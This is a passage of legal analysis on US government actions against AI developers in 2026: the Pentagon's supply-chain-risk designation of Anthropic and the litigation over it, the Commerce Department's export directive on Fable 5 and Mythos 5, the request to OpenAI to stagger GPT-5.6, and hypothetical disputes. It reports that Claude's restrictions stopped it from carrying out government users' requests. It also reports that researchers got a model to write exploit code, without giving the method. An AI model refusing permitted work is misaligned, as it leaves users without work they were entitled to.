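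Anthropic replied that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously", so Congress must have meant something similarly hostile. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority disagreed because "manipulate" appears twice in the definition and doesn't always imply a bad motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but thought the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press report *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, carried by myMotherLode. The majority added that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because section 3252 is worded differently.

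Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She did not think "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was the kind of risk that allows the government to blacklist a supplier, as quoted in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, from the Argentine news site Formosa Deportiva. Openness matters on this reading because a buyer who has been told what a product won't do can go elsewhere, while a saboteur's buyer gets no warning.

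Her reading also fits the usual rule that a general word at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific words before it. The majority can answer that the list also includes "extract data," which needn't be malicious, and that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, although it had written "an adversary" eight years earlier.

In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own statements describe a different kind of threat. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, called the decision troubling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

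The main difficulty with the majority's reading is its breadth. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. OpenAI says it controls the safety filters on the system it supplies to the Pentagon, so it too appears to manipulate how its product functions. If that is enough to meet the definition, the remaining safeguards are the requirements that an exclusion be necessary and that no less intrusive measure would suffice. How much these requirements protect a developer depends on how closely judges examine the evidence that they have been met.

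### Did the evidence support the fear?

Lin called the record "slim" and found no explanation in it of how Anthropic could disable a model already in use. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not contradict, that a deployed Claude model doesn't change and that the company can't access it. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department tests before deciding whether to install it. In March Michael swore that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates.

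The timing also counted against the government. Hegseth announced the decision on Friday 27 February, Michael dated his memo the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the designation on Tuesday. The department had recorded no earlier concern about Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. On 4 March, two days after describing the company as an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

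She also found procedural errors:

- Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that officials had considered any. His six identical notices to congressional committees did not discuss the alternatives either, as the statute required.
- The department's own rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was also negotiating the contract.

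The D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for the exclusion. The government had dropped its claim in that court that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after deployment, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

The two courts described the same kinds of incidents differently. Katsas wrote that Claude's restrictions had stopped it "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. The refusals Lin discussed occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. Katsas thought the dispute about the overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Lin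 found that nobody had shown what the executive's question meant, and that Amodei had told the department before the exclusion that he did not object to the use.

The definitions explain much of this difference. Under section 3252, the government needed a reason to expect sabotage by an adversary, and it had almost none. As the majority read section 4713, the government needed only a reason to expect that Claude might refuse something the department wanted, and Anthropic's own descriptions of how it trains Claude supplied one. Deference mattered less under that reading because the government had so little to prove. Lin wrote that her result would be the same with "maximum deference", while the majority asked whether the department had "reasonably feared" manipulation.

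The majority's conclusion can still be challenged on whether the exclusion was necessary. If the department tests each new model and chooses when to install it, an update can't arrive without its consent. Testing can't cover every situation, though, and a model that passes may later refuse an unusual request. Section 4713 required officials to rule out less intrusive measures, which might have included more testing or buying from another supplier. A post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, pointed out that the department didn't wind down the relationship through ordinary purchasing channels before it turned to the rarely used statute.

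The government's best answer is that ending its own contract would leave Claude in other companies' products. Lin replied that ordinary rules already stop contractors from giving most subcontracts above $45,000 to companies the government has barred. But the rule she cited has an exception for off-the-shelf products, which might include Claude, and it applies only after the government has barred the company through a process with its own protections.

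### Was it punishment for speaking?

The First Amendment forbids officials from punishing a company for its opinions. In the Ninth Circuit, the company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can then win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

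Lin found that Anthropic had shown all three. In his post, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and in his memo, Michael treated its public statements as a reason for distrust. Lin rejected the government's argument that speech connected with contract negotiations is unprotected. At the hearing, she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

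The government has more freedom to react to speech by its employees and contractors than to other people's speech. Lin thought this did not apply because the orders went well beyond choosing a supplier. Trump had banned Anthropic even from agencies with no part in national security, and Hegseth had told military contractors to stop all business with it, including business unrelated to the military. The Justice Department conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors. It also told the court that the formal designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

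The D.C. Circuit rejected the free-speech claim. Katsas wrote that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. In the April order, all three judges, including Henderson, had already described a refusal by Anthropic as the "impetus" for the determination. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) includes extracts of that order.

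The courts disagreed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin considered the social media posts, which contained the most hostile language, as government action in their own right. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a formal purchasing decision. But the courts also drew different conclusions about why the same officials acted as they did in the same week.

Michael's email of 4 March suggests both that he didn't really think Anthropic was a saboteur, as Lin found, and that the contract term was what mattered to him, as the majority found. Lin read a government filing as conceding that Anthropic couldn't have avoided the measures by accepting the terms on 27 February. This is a weak point in her reasoning, because Hegseth's ultimatum three days earlier implied that it could have. The contract term probably explains why the department wanted to stop using Claude, but it doesn't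 explain why Hegseth told unrelated companies to stop dealing with Anthropic.

### Did Anthropic deserve a hearing first?

Section 4713 normally requires the department to give a supplier notice and a chance to respond before it decides. If the Secretary finds an urgent national security interest, the department can give notice afterwards. Hegseth made that finding on 3 March, and Anthropic received its notice by email the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

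The D.C. Circuit thought this was fair, because the department had promptly given Anthropic its reasons and then let the company contest them. Lin, who reviewed the other designation, found that Anthropic had learned its factual basis only through her case. Relying on *Ralls* and later decisions, she held that the department should have disclosed the unclassified material and heard the company first, unless it could show a particular need for speed. A short exchange beforehand could have corrected the mistaken belief that Anthropic could control Claude remotely.

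The Chinese company Hesai did better in the D.C. Circuit five weeks before Anthropic lost there. The Pentagon had put Hesai on a public list of Chinese military companies, and on 18 August the court held that the department should have heard from Hesai before listing it. The judges sent the listing back to the department without cancelling it. The next day, Anthropic's lawyers told the panel in their case about a new decision, presumably this one.

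The finding of urgency is the obvious difference between the cases, but the facts here gave it weak support. The department had used Claude for about two years, had negotiated over the limits for months and gave itself another 180 days to remove the product. A week's notice would have taken 4 per cent of that period. Judges seldom question an official's view of urgency during a war, and this case shows that a supplier can lose a great deal as a result.

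The process for objecting after the exclusion was also slow. On 4 June, three months after the exclusion, Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had received the department's decision on reconsideration. The deadline for removing Anthropic's products fell at the beginning of September, more than three weeks before the court ruled.

### What stayed secret and what came out

Although the dispute concerned a model on classified networks, both courts seem to have decided it on public evidence. The Totten bar was always unlikely to be an obstacle, because officials had acknowledged the relationship. Lin noted that the government had filed its entire administrative record on her public docket, and reasoned that it could therefore hardly claim that sensitive information had prevented it from giving notice.

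The published docket entries for Anthropic's case in the D.C. Circuit list no sealed or classified filing and no claim of privilege. They stop on 26 August, after the parties filed their briefs but a month before the ruling. The majority cited a 422-page public appendix for much of its account.

The litigation therefore made public a good deal that the two sides would normally have kept to themselves:

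- Emails between Amodei and Michael over three months, with the draft contract language they exchanged.
- Michael's memo and the department's internal papers on the designation.
- Details of Claude Gov, including the fact that it records risk scores for users' prompts but can't send those scores to Anthropic or block a request.
- Messages inside civilian agencies as they hurried to cut off Claude. A State Department message explained an instruction to cancel everything with the words "Per POTUS", meaning the President.

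Lawsuits can be a better source than FOIA because the government must produce the evidence behind a decision in order to defend it, whereas a person who requests the same papers under FOIA has to overcome each exemption. But a lawsuit can also expose the developer's confidential information. The record included a news article about an internal memo in which Amodei accused the Pentagon and OpenAI of lying about their deal, and the government quoted it against the company.

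### Where the cases stand

Lin cancelled the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's order to contractors, and decided to issue a permanent injunction. She refused to delay it for a week, because the government had been under her temporary order for five months without showing any harm. The injunction still allows the department to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

Anthropic won only part of its case in California. Lin held that the agencies that carried out the measures had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, but four bodies that had taken no part, among them the Federal Reserve Board, won on every claim. Anthropic also argued that the agencies had no legal authority to cut it off on Trump's orders. Lin accepted this argument for the Pentagon and eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, but rejected it for five others,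 including the Commerce Department and NASA, because Anthropic hadn't shown that their decisions were final. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, had only suspended access until it received further guidance. Lin also rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because Anthropic had barely argued it.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling matters more than Lin's for military sales because it lets the department keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in military work. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and its contractors' other customers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the section 4713 exclusion as in force.

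The government appealed Lin's temporary order in April, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has appealed her final decision. The deadline, normally 60 days after the judgment, would have fallen around late October.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the court had not announced a decision by mid-November. If the court agrees, it will ordinarily set aside the panel's judgment while it reconsiders the case. The exclusion would remain in force unless the judges also suspended it, which the panel refused to do in April.

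## Can courts look behind an agreement that is called voluntary?

Courts can look behind the label, and judges have found coercion in arrangements that officials described as advice or a voluntary programme. But someone has to bring the case, and the court must have power to hear it. Both conditions are hard to meet in disputes involving AI developers. The government's strongest leverage over developers is export control, and Congress has put most export-control decisions outside ordinary judicial review. A developer may therefore agree to terms that the government could not lawfully have imposed.

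Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March 2026, five days after it received formal notice of its exclusion. When the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw two models in June, Anthropic negotiated instead.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 went only to a few cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a government directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it turned both models off for everyone.

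Nobody disputes that the directive existed, although the government did not publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later confirmed publicly that the department had relaxed the controls.

The reasons are less certain. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same code, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Administration officials maintain that Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). No court has tested either account.

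On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's foreign employees, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to report malicious activity, and to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments.

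Anthropic says its commitments combine existing work with new proposals of its own. They include earlier government access to models and safeguards, staff to work alongside the government's evaluators, and computing power for government research. To decide whether the company agreed freely, a court would have to find out which of these it would have offered anyway. Lutnick's letter is good evidence that at least some of the commitments were a condition of lifting the controls.

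### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 without any published order. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (26 June 2026), the company wrote that it had shown the government the models' abilities and, "at their request", was starting with a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. It added that this should not become "the long-term default".

Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list of customers. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback, but also that customers needed government clearance. Quartz (2026) quotes a staff memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was approving access "customer by customer". The first group had 20 partners.

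The most serious allegation, which has the weakest support, is that Lutnick called Altman and warned him not to release GPT-5.6 publicly without prior approval. Tom's Hardware reported this from unnamed sources. On 7 July another unnamed source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light after tests by CAISI and meetings with company experts. A White House official denied it, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." OpenAI released the model two days later.

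OpenAI itself documented the request and its reluctance, but the threat is only reported and the need for approval is disputed. The law treats a request very differently from a threat.

### Why export controls are hard to challenge

Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts the Commerce Department's export-control functions from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act. Commerce doesn't have to invite public comment under that Act before imposing a control, and a developer can't ask a judge to set the control aside as arbitrary. The exceptions concern penalties. A developer facing a fine for defying a control would get a formal hearing, but wilful violations are crimes, so few companies would choose that route.

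Congress first adopted the exemption in 1949, when it saw export controls as a temporary extension of wartime measures. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, recommended repealing it. The Conference found that exporters often couldn't learn why Commerce had refused a licence and had no way to challenge the refusal. It thought judges could review officials' legal interpretations and factual findings while still leaving them wide discretion. Congress kept the exemption when it rewrote the statute in 2018.

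A challenger can still argue that Commerce acted entirely outside its powers, but this rarely succeeds. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit rejected this argument from Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that Commerce had blacklisted over alleged forced labour. The company had to show that Commerce had violated a clear and specific command in the statute, and it could not.

The June directive would be vulnerable under ordinary review. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and on a regulation about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights (the numerical files that training produces), as controlled technology. It had also concluded in advisory opinions from 2009,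 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access.

An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considers whether Commerce could have treated a model's dangerous answers as the export, since users do receive those, but notes that the letter named the models and identified no particular outputs. Lawfare is more favourable to the government, finding "at least a facially plausible legal framework". Commerce often sends private letters that require a licence, mostly to chip companies about sales to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

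These doubts probably wouldn't satisfy the D.C. Circuit's test, because stretching the word "export" doesn't defy a clear command. A challenger might do better with section 4817, which grants the power over emerging technologies, because it has its own requirement for public comment when officials identify a technology for control. The government would reply that the same section allows interim controls by letter.

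### Constitutional claims survive

In 1982 the CIA dismissed a covert electronics technician after he told the agency he was gay. The law let the director dismiss any employee whenever he thought it "necessary or advisable in the interests of the United States". In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that this wording gave judges no standard to apply under the Administrative Procedure Act. But it let the man pursue his constitutional claims, because Congress must speak clearly if it wants to stop courts from hearing them. Chief Justice Rehnquist thought trial judges could control the exchange of evidence well enough to protect the agency's secrets.

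Section 4821 doesn't mention constitutional claims, so under *Webster* a developer should be able to bring them. The government could object that the exemption also removes the government's consent to be sued in the APA. A developer could answer by suing Lutnick as an official, since courts have long allowed suits to stop officials from acting unconstitutionally.

The developer would need a real constitutional claim, however. The Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that officials who exceed a statute do not, for that reason alone, violate the Constitution. There are three possibilities:

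- **Retaliation.** Just Security noted speculation that Commerce had singled out Anthropic because of its quarrel with the Pentagon, where Judge Lin found unlawful punishment for speech. The evidence about Commerce is much thinner, and the similar request to OpenAI counts against the theory.
- **Due process.** *Ralls* gave a company the right to see the unclassified reasons for an order against it. Anthropic wrote that the directive contained no specific details and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. This looks like the strongest of the three, but winning it might bring only an explanation and a chance to reply.
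- **Free speech in software.** A law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online challenged earlier export rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It is less clear that it protects access to a model on a company's servers.

### When a request becomes a threat

The coercion cases began with a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban books. It sent distributors lists of titles it thought unsuitable for young people, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited distributors to ask what they had done in response. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The state argued that the commission only gave advice, but in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court looked "through forms to the substance" and ruled against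 the commission. Publishers brought the case, although the notices had gone to the distributor.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the head of New York's financial regulator had allegedly told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the National Rifle Association had stated a valid claim. Officials may try to persuade, but they may not use the threat of legal action to suppress speech. To tell the difference, judges look at the official's words and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

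OpenAI could make a fair showing on all four if the reported call took place. Lutnick had shown two weeks earlier what he could do to a model. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the action against Anthropic was itself an implicit threat to every developer. That is plausible, but a judge would find it much harder to act on an implicit threat than on a witness's account of a call.

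Both cases also concerned speech that officials wanted to suppress. Whatever its view of the pressure, a court might decide that the cases don't apply to officials who delay a model because it can find software flaws.

Anyone other than the developer also faces a problem with standing. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users and two states complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid and elections. The Court held, by six votes to three, that they lacked standing. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating posts, and the users had not linked particular removals to particular officials or shown that officials were likely to cause more removals of their posts.

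A customer who had to wait for GPT-5.6 could overcome part of this problem, because OpenAI wrote that it had restricted access at the government's request. But OpenAI also gave its own reason in the same announcement, that tests can't capture every way people might misuse such a capable model. Because the wait is over, the customer would also have to show that officials were likely to delay another model it needed.

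Contract law has a separate doctrine of duress. A company can escape an agreement with the government if it had no real alternative and the government's wrongful acts put it in that position. A good-faith threat to use a lawful power doesn't count as wrongful. Anthropic would therefore have to prove that the June directive was unlawful before a court could release it from its commitments, and section 4821 makes that difficult.

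### Is the voluntary framework really a rule?

Federal agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before making it binding. The best precedent for applying this requirement to a voluntary programme involves the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which inspects workplaces. In the 1990s it placed about 12,500 employers with high injury rates on a list for inspection. Those that joined its "cooperative" programme could cut their chance of inspection by 70 to 90 per cent, but they had to adopt safety measures that went beyond what the law required. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Department of Labor* (1999), the D.C. Circuit held that the agency should have taken public comments first, calling the programme's voluntary form "but a veil for the threat it obscures".

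A developer's choice under the White House's review framework may be similar, if refusing to submit a model makes an export control more likely. But the safety agency had written the consequence into its own programme, whereas no public document connects the framework with export controls. Outsiders can't check the framework because the White House has refused Protect Democracy's request to release it. Without the text, or a witness who could describe how officials use it, this claim would probably fail. A challenger would also have to identify a final agency action, and the government could rely on the APA's exception for military and foreign affairs functions.

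Officials need little statutory authority to accept a test that a developer freely offers, but they need a statute to compel one. No statute creates a licence for releasing AI models, and under Trump's June order, nothing in the section on the framework authorises one either. That clause limits only what the section authorises. Commerce relied on other law for the export controls that followed ten days later, which the Center for American Progress calls a "stark contradiction" of the clause. The Federal Register text of the order also rules out any right that a private party could enforce in court, so a developer couldn't sue to enforce the clause.

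The White House denies that it gives permission for releases, which helps it in a lawsuit because there is then no decision to review. But the denial would also help a developer that released a model without waiting, because officials could hardly punish the company for lacking an approval that doesn't exist. They would have to use another power against it, and export control is the obvious one.

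### Why the company with the best case rarely sues

The law professors Steven Davidoff and David Zaring described a similar pattern in the 2008 financial crisis. In *Regulation by Deal* (2009), they argued that officials rescued banks mainly by negotiating transactions, which let them stretch their legal powers further than issuing rules would have. On 13 October 2008, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson called in the heads of nine large banks and asked them to accept a combined $125 billion of government capital. His talking points, released the next year through a FOIA request, included a warning that the banks' regulators would require them to take the capital if they refused. All nine agreed that day.

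The insurance company AIG gave the government almost 80 per cent of its shares in return for a loan. AIG's board decided not to sue, but a large shareholder, Starr International, did. In 2015 a judge of the Court of Federal Claims found that the Federal Reserve had no legal power to take the shares, even though the board had agreed. He awarded no damages, because the shares would have been worthless without the loan. In 2017 the Federal Circuit held that Starr could not bring the claim because it belonged to AIG.

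AI developers have the same reasons to settle. They will need the government's goodwill for the next model, and the current one loses value every month it stays off the market. Anthropic got Fable 5 back in less than three weeks by negotiating. A lawsuit might not have been much slower, since Judge Lin blocked the Pentagon's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. But the company would have had weaker claims against Commerce, and it would have spent those weeks fighting the officials who could restore its product.

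A developer's customers and rivals have less to lose by suing than the developer does. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June over the loss of Fable 5 and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the government directive (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the directive went beyond the export-control statute (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026).

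Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the government could argue that nothing was left to decide. Legion could respond by citing *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), where the Supreme Court let a man continue his suit after the FBI took him off the No Fly List, because the government hadn't shown that it wouldn't put him back. Lutnick expressly kept the option of reimposing the controls. It is unclear whether a judge has ruled on any of this. Even if the suit could continue, Legion would still face section 4821.

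### The government's answer

Officials can defend these arrangements as faster than public rulemaking, which takes months. Commerce acted three days after Fable 5 came out. If Amazon's discovery had been as dangerous as officials feared, attackers could have used it while a rulemaking was under way. Negotiation also let Lutnick adjust the controls as he learned more, first for a list of named organisations and then for everyone.

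They can also argue that the consent was real. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic withdrew its models (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Axios also reported that Altman called the experience "a very productive process" in a television interview. Anthropic itself believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

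Early cooperation is stronger evidence of voluntariness than Altman's praise, which came the day after OpenAI announced the wide release, when the company knew it would need officials' goodwill again. But even the early cooperation followed the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the June order "voluntary in form" but notes how extensive a review process it creates. Critics whom Roytburg and Nolan quote go further and describe an improvised licensing system with no published criteria and no appeal.

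The argument from speed is sound for the first few days, but it doesn't justify leaving Anthropic to work out the government's reasons for itself, or preventing a court from examining them afterwards. Congress has already combined quick action with later review in the supply-chain statute. Anthropic lost its challenge under that statute, but it got a ruling on the government's reasons within months.

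## How would three typical disputes fare?

No reported case has decided whether a developer can recover for a leaked test model, whether a rival can challenge a competitor's secret head start, or whether a secret government test protects a developer from claims by people its model has harmed. The three disputes below are hypothetical, and their outcomes are predictions based on existing law.

### The test model that got out

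A developer called Alder signs a testing agreement with CAISI and hands over a new model with its safeguards removed. Five weeks later, criminals post the model's files online. Access logs show that an evaluator had copied the files to an ordinary laptop. Alder then learns that officials also gave the model to a second agency, which used it to write hacking tools.

Alder's best claim is for breach of the agreement, in the Court of Federal Claims. Alder must first show that there was a binding promise, so the claim fails if it signed a memorandum of understanding that only describes plans for cooperation. If the agreement limits the model to testing by named staff, the leak and the reuse both breach it.

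Alder would still have to prove its loss. Suppose it expected the model to earn $90 million, and the model earned only $50 million after the leak. Its claim starts at $40 million, but the government can subtract whatever Alder would have lost to newer rival models anyway.

The Trade Secrets Act makes such leaks by federal employees a crime, but the Supreme Court held in 1979 that companies can't sue under it. A company can ask a district judge to stop a planned disclosure that the Act forbids, though this doesn't help Alder once the files are online.

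Alder could also argue that the government took its property. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation for that, and the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984) held that a trade secret can count as property. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data about its pesticides, which it had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in order to sell them. Congress later let the agency publish much of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. Whether this was a taking depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

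- Before October 1972 the pesticide statute promised no secrecy for such data, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of it.
- From then until September 1978 companies could mark data as trade secrets, and the statute guaranteed their confidentiality. Breaking that guarantee could be a taking.
- After that the statute set out how the agency could use and publish the data, and Monsanto accepted those terms by submitting more.

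An explicit promise in the testing agreement would put Alder in the same position as Monsanto in the middle period. A CRADA might do the same, since it comes with a statutory ban on disclosing the company's trade secrets. The Trade Secrets Act alone would not be enough, since the Court called it "not a guarantee of confidentiality". Executive Order 14409 also requires officials to protect what developers give them, but the government would point out that the order creates no enforceable rights.

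The takings claim fits the reuse better than the leak, because officials chose to pass the model on, whereas an evaluator who breaks the rules isn't taking property on the government's behalf. Courts also tend to have a company rely on its contract if the contract covers the problem, so the takings claim is mainly useful if the agreement isn't binding.

If the agreement allowed officials to share the model, they would argue that Alder had agreed voluntarily. Monsanto lost a similar dispute over having to surrender data in order to sell pesticides. But in 2015 the Supreme Court refused to apply that reasoning to raisin growers who had to give up part of their crop, because selling raisins isn't a special benefit that the government grants. Releasing an AI model needs no licence either, although a judge might treat a model that can write attack code more like a pesticide.

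The last dispute, over negligence, would fall under the Federal Tort Claims Act. The Act lets people sue the United States in district court over its employees' wrongful acts, after first taking the claim to the agency. It excludes claims based on a "discretionary function", even when officials abuse their discretion. This exception protects policy choices, but not breaches of a specific rule. In 1988, for example, the Supreme Court let a family whose baby caught polio from a vaccine pursue their claim that officials had licensed it without legally required test data.

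If CAISI's rules required model files to stay on a machine with no network connection, the evaluator broke a specific rule and Alder's claim could proceed. If they required only "appropriate" security, the government would argue that the level of protection was a policy choice. Alder's best precedent is a 2005 decision in which the D.C. Circuit let a drug company sue over manufacturing secrets that the Food and Drug Administration had posted on its website, because officials had no discretion to publish information they were legally required to keep secret.

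Alder would probably recover some money for the leak, perhaps in a settlement, if it had a signed promise about who could hold the model and for what purpose. Without that promise, its chances would be poor. The reuse claim would be riskier even with that promise, because the second agency might invoke the state secrets privilege to protect its hacking tools.

The closest real case is xAI's challenge to a California law, though it concerns required disclosure rather than a leak. xAI argues that the state is taking its trade secrets by making developers publish summaries of their training data. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the statute doesn't specify how detailed the "high-level summary" must be, so it is hard to tell how much secret information xAI would lose. Commentators quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* expected California to win. The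 Ninth Circuit had not ruled as of August 2026, when LASST, a legal nonprofit that backs the law, described its brief.

### The rival's head start

Two developers, Birch and Cedar, submit similar models under the White House's voluntary framework. Officials finish with Cedar's model in eight days and accept 60 of its customers as trusted partners. Birch waits the full 30 days, and officials accept 15 of its customers. A bank that had planned to buy from Birch signs with Cedar instead. A former Cedar employee then tells Birch about a secret letter in which officials promised Cedar quick treatment.

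Birch sues in federal district court in Washington under the APA. It probably has standing, because it competes directly with Cedar and lost a customer. The first serious obstacle is showing that officials made a final decision. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* asserts that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release products and which customers get access. The White House says it neither requires nor grants permission. If the judge accepts that account, Birch was free to release its model on the first day and chose to wait.

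Birch also has to show that officials caused the difference. Developers often choose their own early customers, so the difference might be due to Cedar proposing a better list. For example, Anthropic announced on 2 June 2026 that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to its cybersecurity programme, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

The government would then argue that the case is moot, since Birch's 30 days are over. Federal courts make an exception for disputes that are too short to litigate and likely to happen again to the same party. A 30-day review fits this exception well, as long as Birch plans to submit another model.

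Even if Birch overcomes these obstacles, it has little law to rely on. The framework has no published criteria for officials to have violated, and the order behind it gives private parties no rights. Birch could argue that the Constitution forbids officials to single out one company for no reason, but almost any rational explanation defeats that claim. Officials might say that Birch's model gave more help with biological weapons, and a judge would probably defer to them.

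Birch could sue Cedar instead, but antitrust law generally protects companies that ask the government for favourable treatment. It treats agreements among competitors differently. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) mentions a separate suit, also reported by CBS News, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business illegally agreed with each other to slow AI development. Birch's complaint is about a promise from officials, and no reported suit by an excluded rival resembles it.

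The court would probably dismiss Birch's case before the judge reads Cedar's letter. An official email telling Birch not to release its model until the review was over would change that, because it would be evidence of a final decision with real consequences. The government would then have to explain why it treated the two companies differently. Birch could win an order requiring equal treatment next time, but it could not recover damages under the APA for the customer it lost.

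### The injury and the secret test

Criminals use a public model from a third developer, Dogwood, to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers for six days. Two patients die. Their families sue Dogwood in a California state court for negligence and defective design, arguing that the model's safeguards were too weak. Dogwood replies that CAISI had tested the model for this danger in a classified evaluation and raised no objection.

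Dogwood might first try to move the case to federal court, arguing that it was acting under federal officials. Philip Morris tried this when smokers sued it over "light" cigarettes, pointing to the government's close supervision of cigarette testing. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument in 2007, because a company doesn't act on the government's behalf just by submitting to its oversight.

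Dogwood's main legal argument would be the government contractor defence, which comes from the death of a Marine helicopter copilot, David Boyle. His helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach in 1983. He survived the impact but drowned, and his father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards and water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded $725,000. In the Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), the justices held that a manufacturer isn't liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if three things are true:

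1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The manufacturer warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government didn't.

Justice Scalia took the idea from the discretionary-function exception. Choosing a helicopter's design involves trading safety against combat effectiveness, and the exception protects the government from being sued over that choice. If its suppliers could be sued instead, they would raise their prices and the government would pay anyway. But he said the defence wouldn't normally cover a stock helicopter ordered by model number, because nobody in government had chosen the position of the hatch.

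Dogwood's model is like the stock helicopter because CAISI specified nothing and examined the model only after Dogwood had designed it. Passing a test also doesn't mean that officials weighed the safeguards against other goals and decided to accept the risk.

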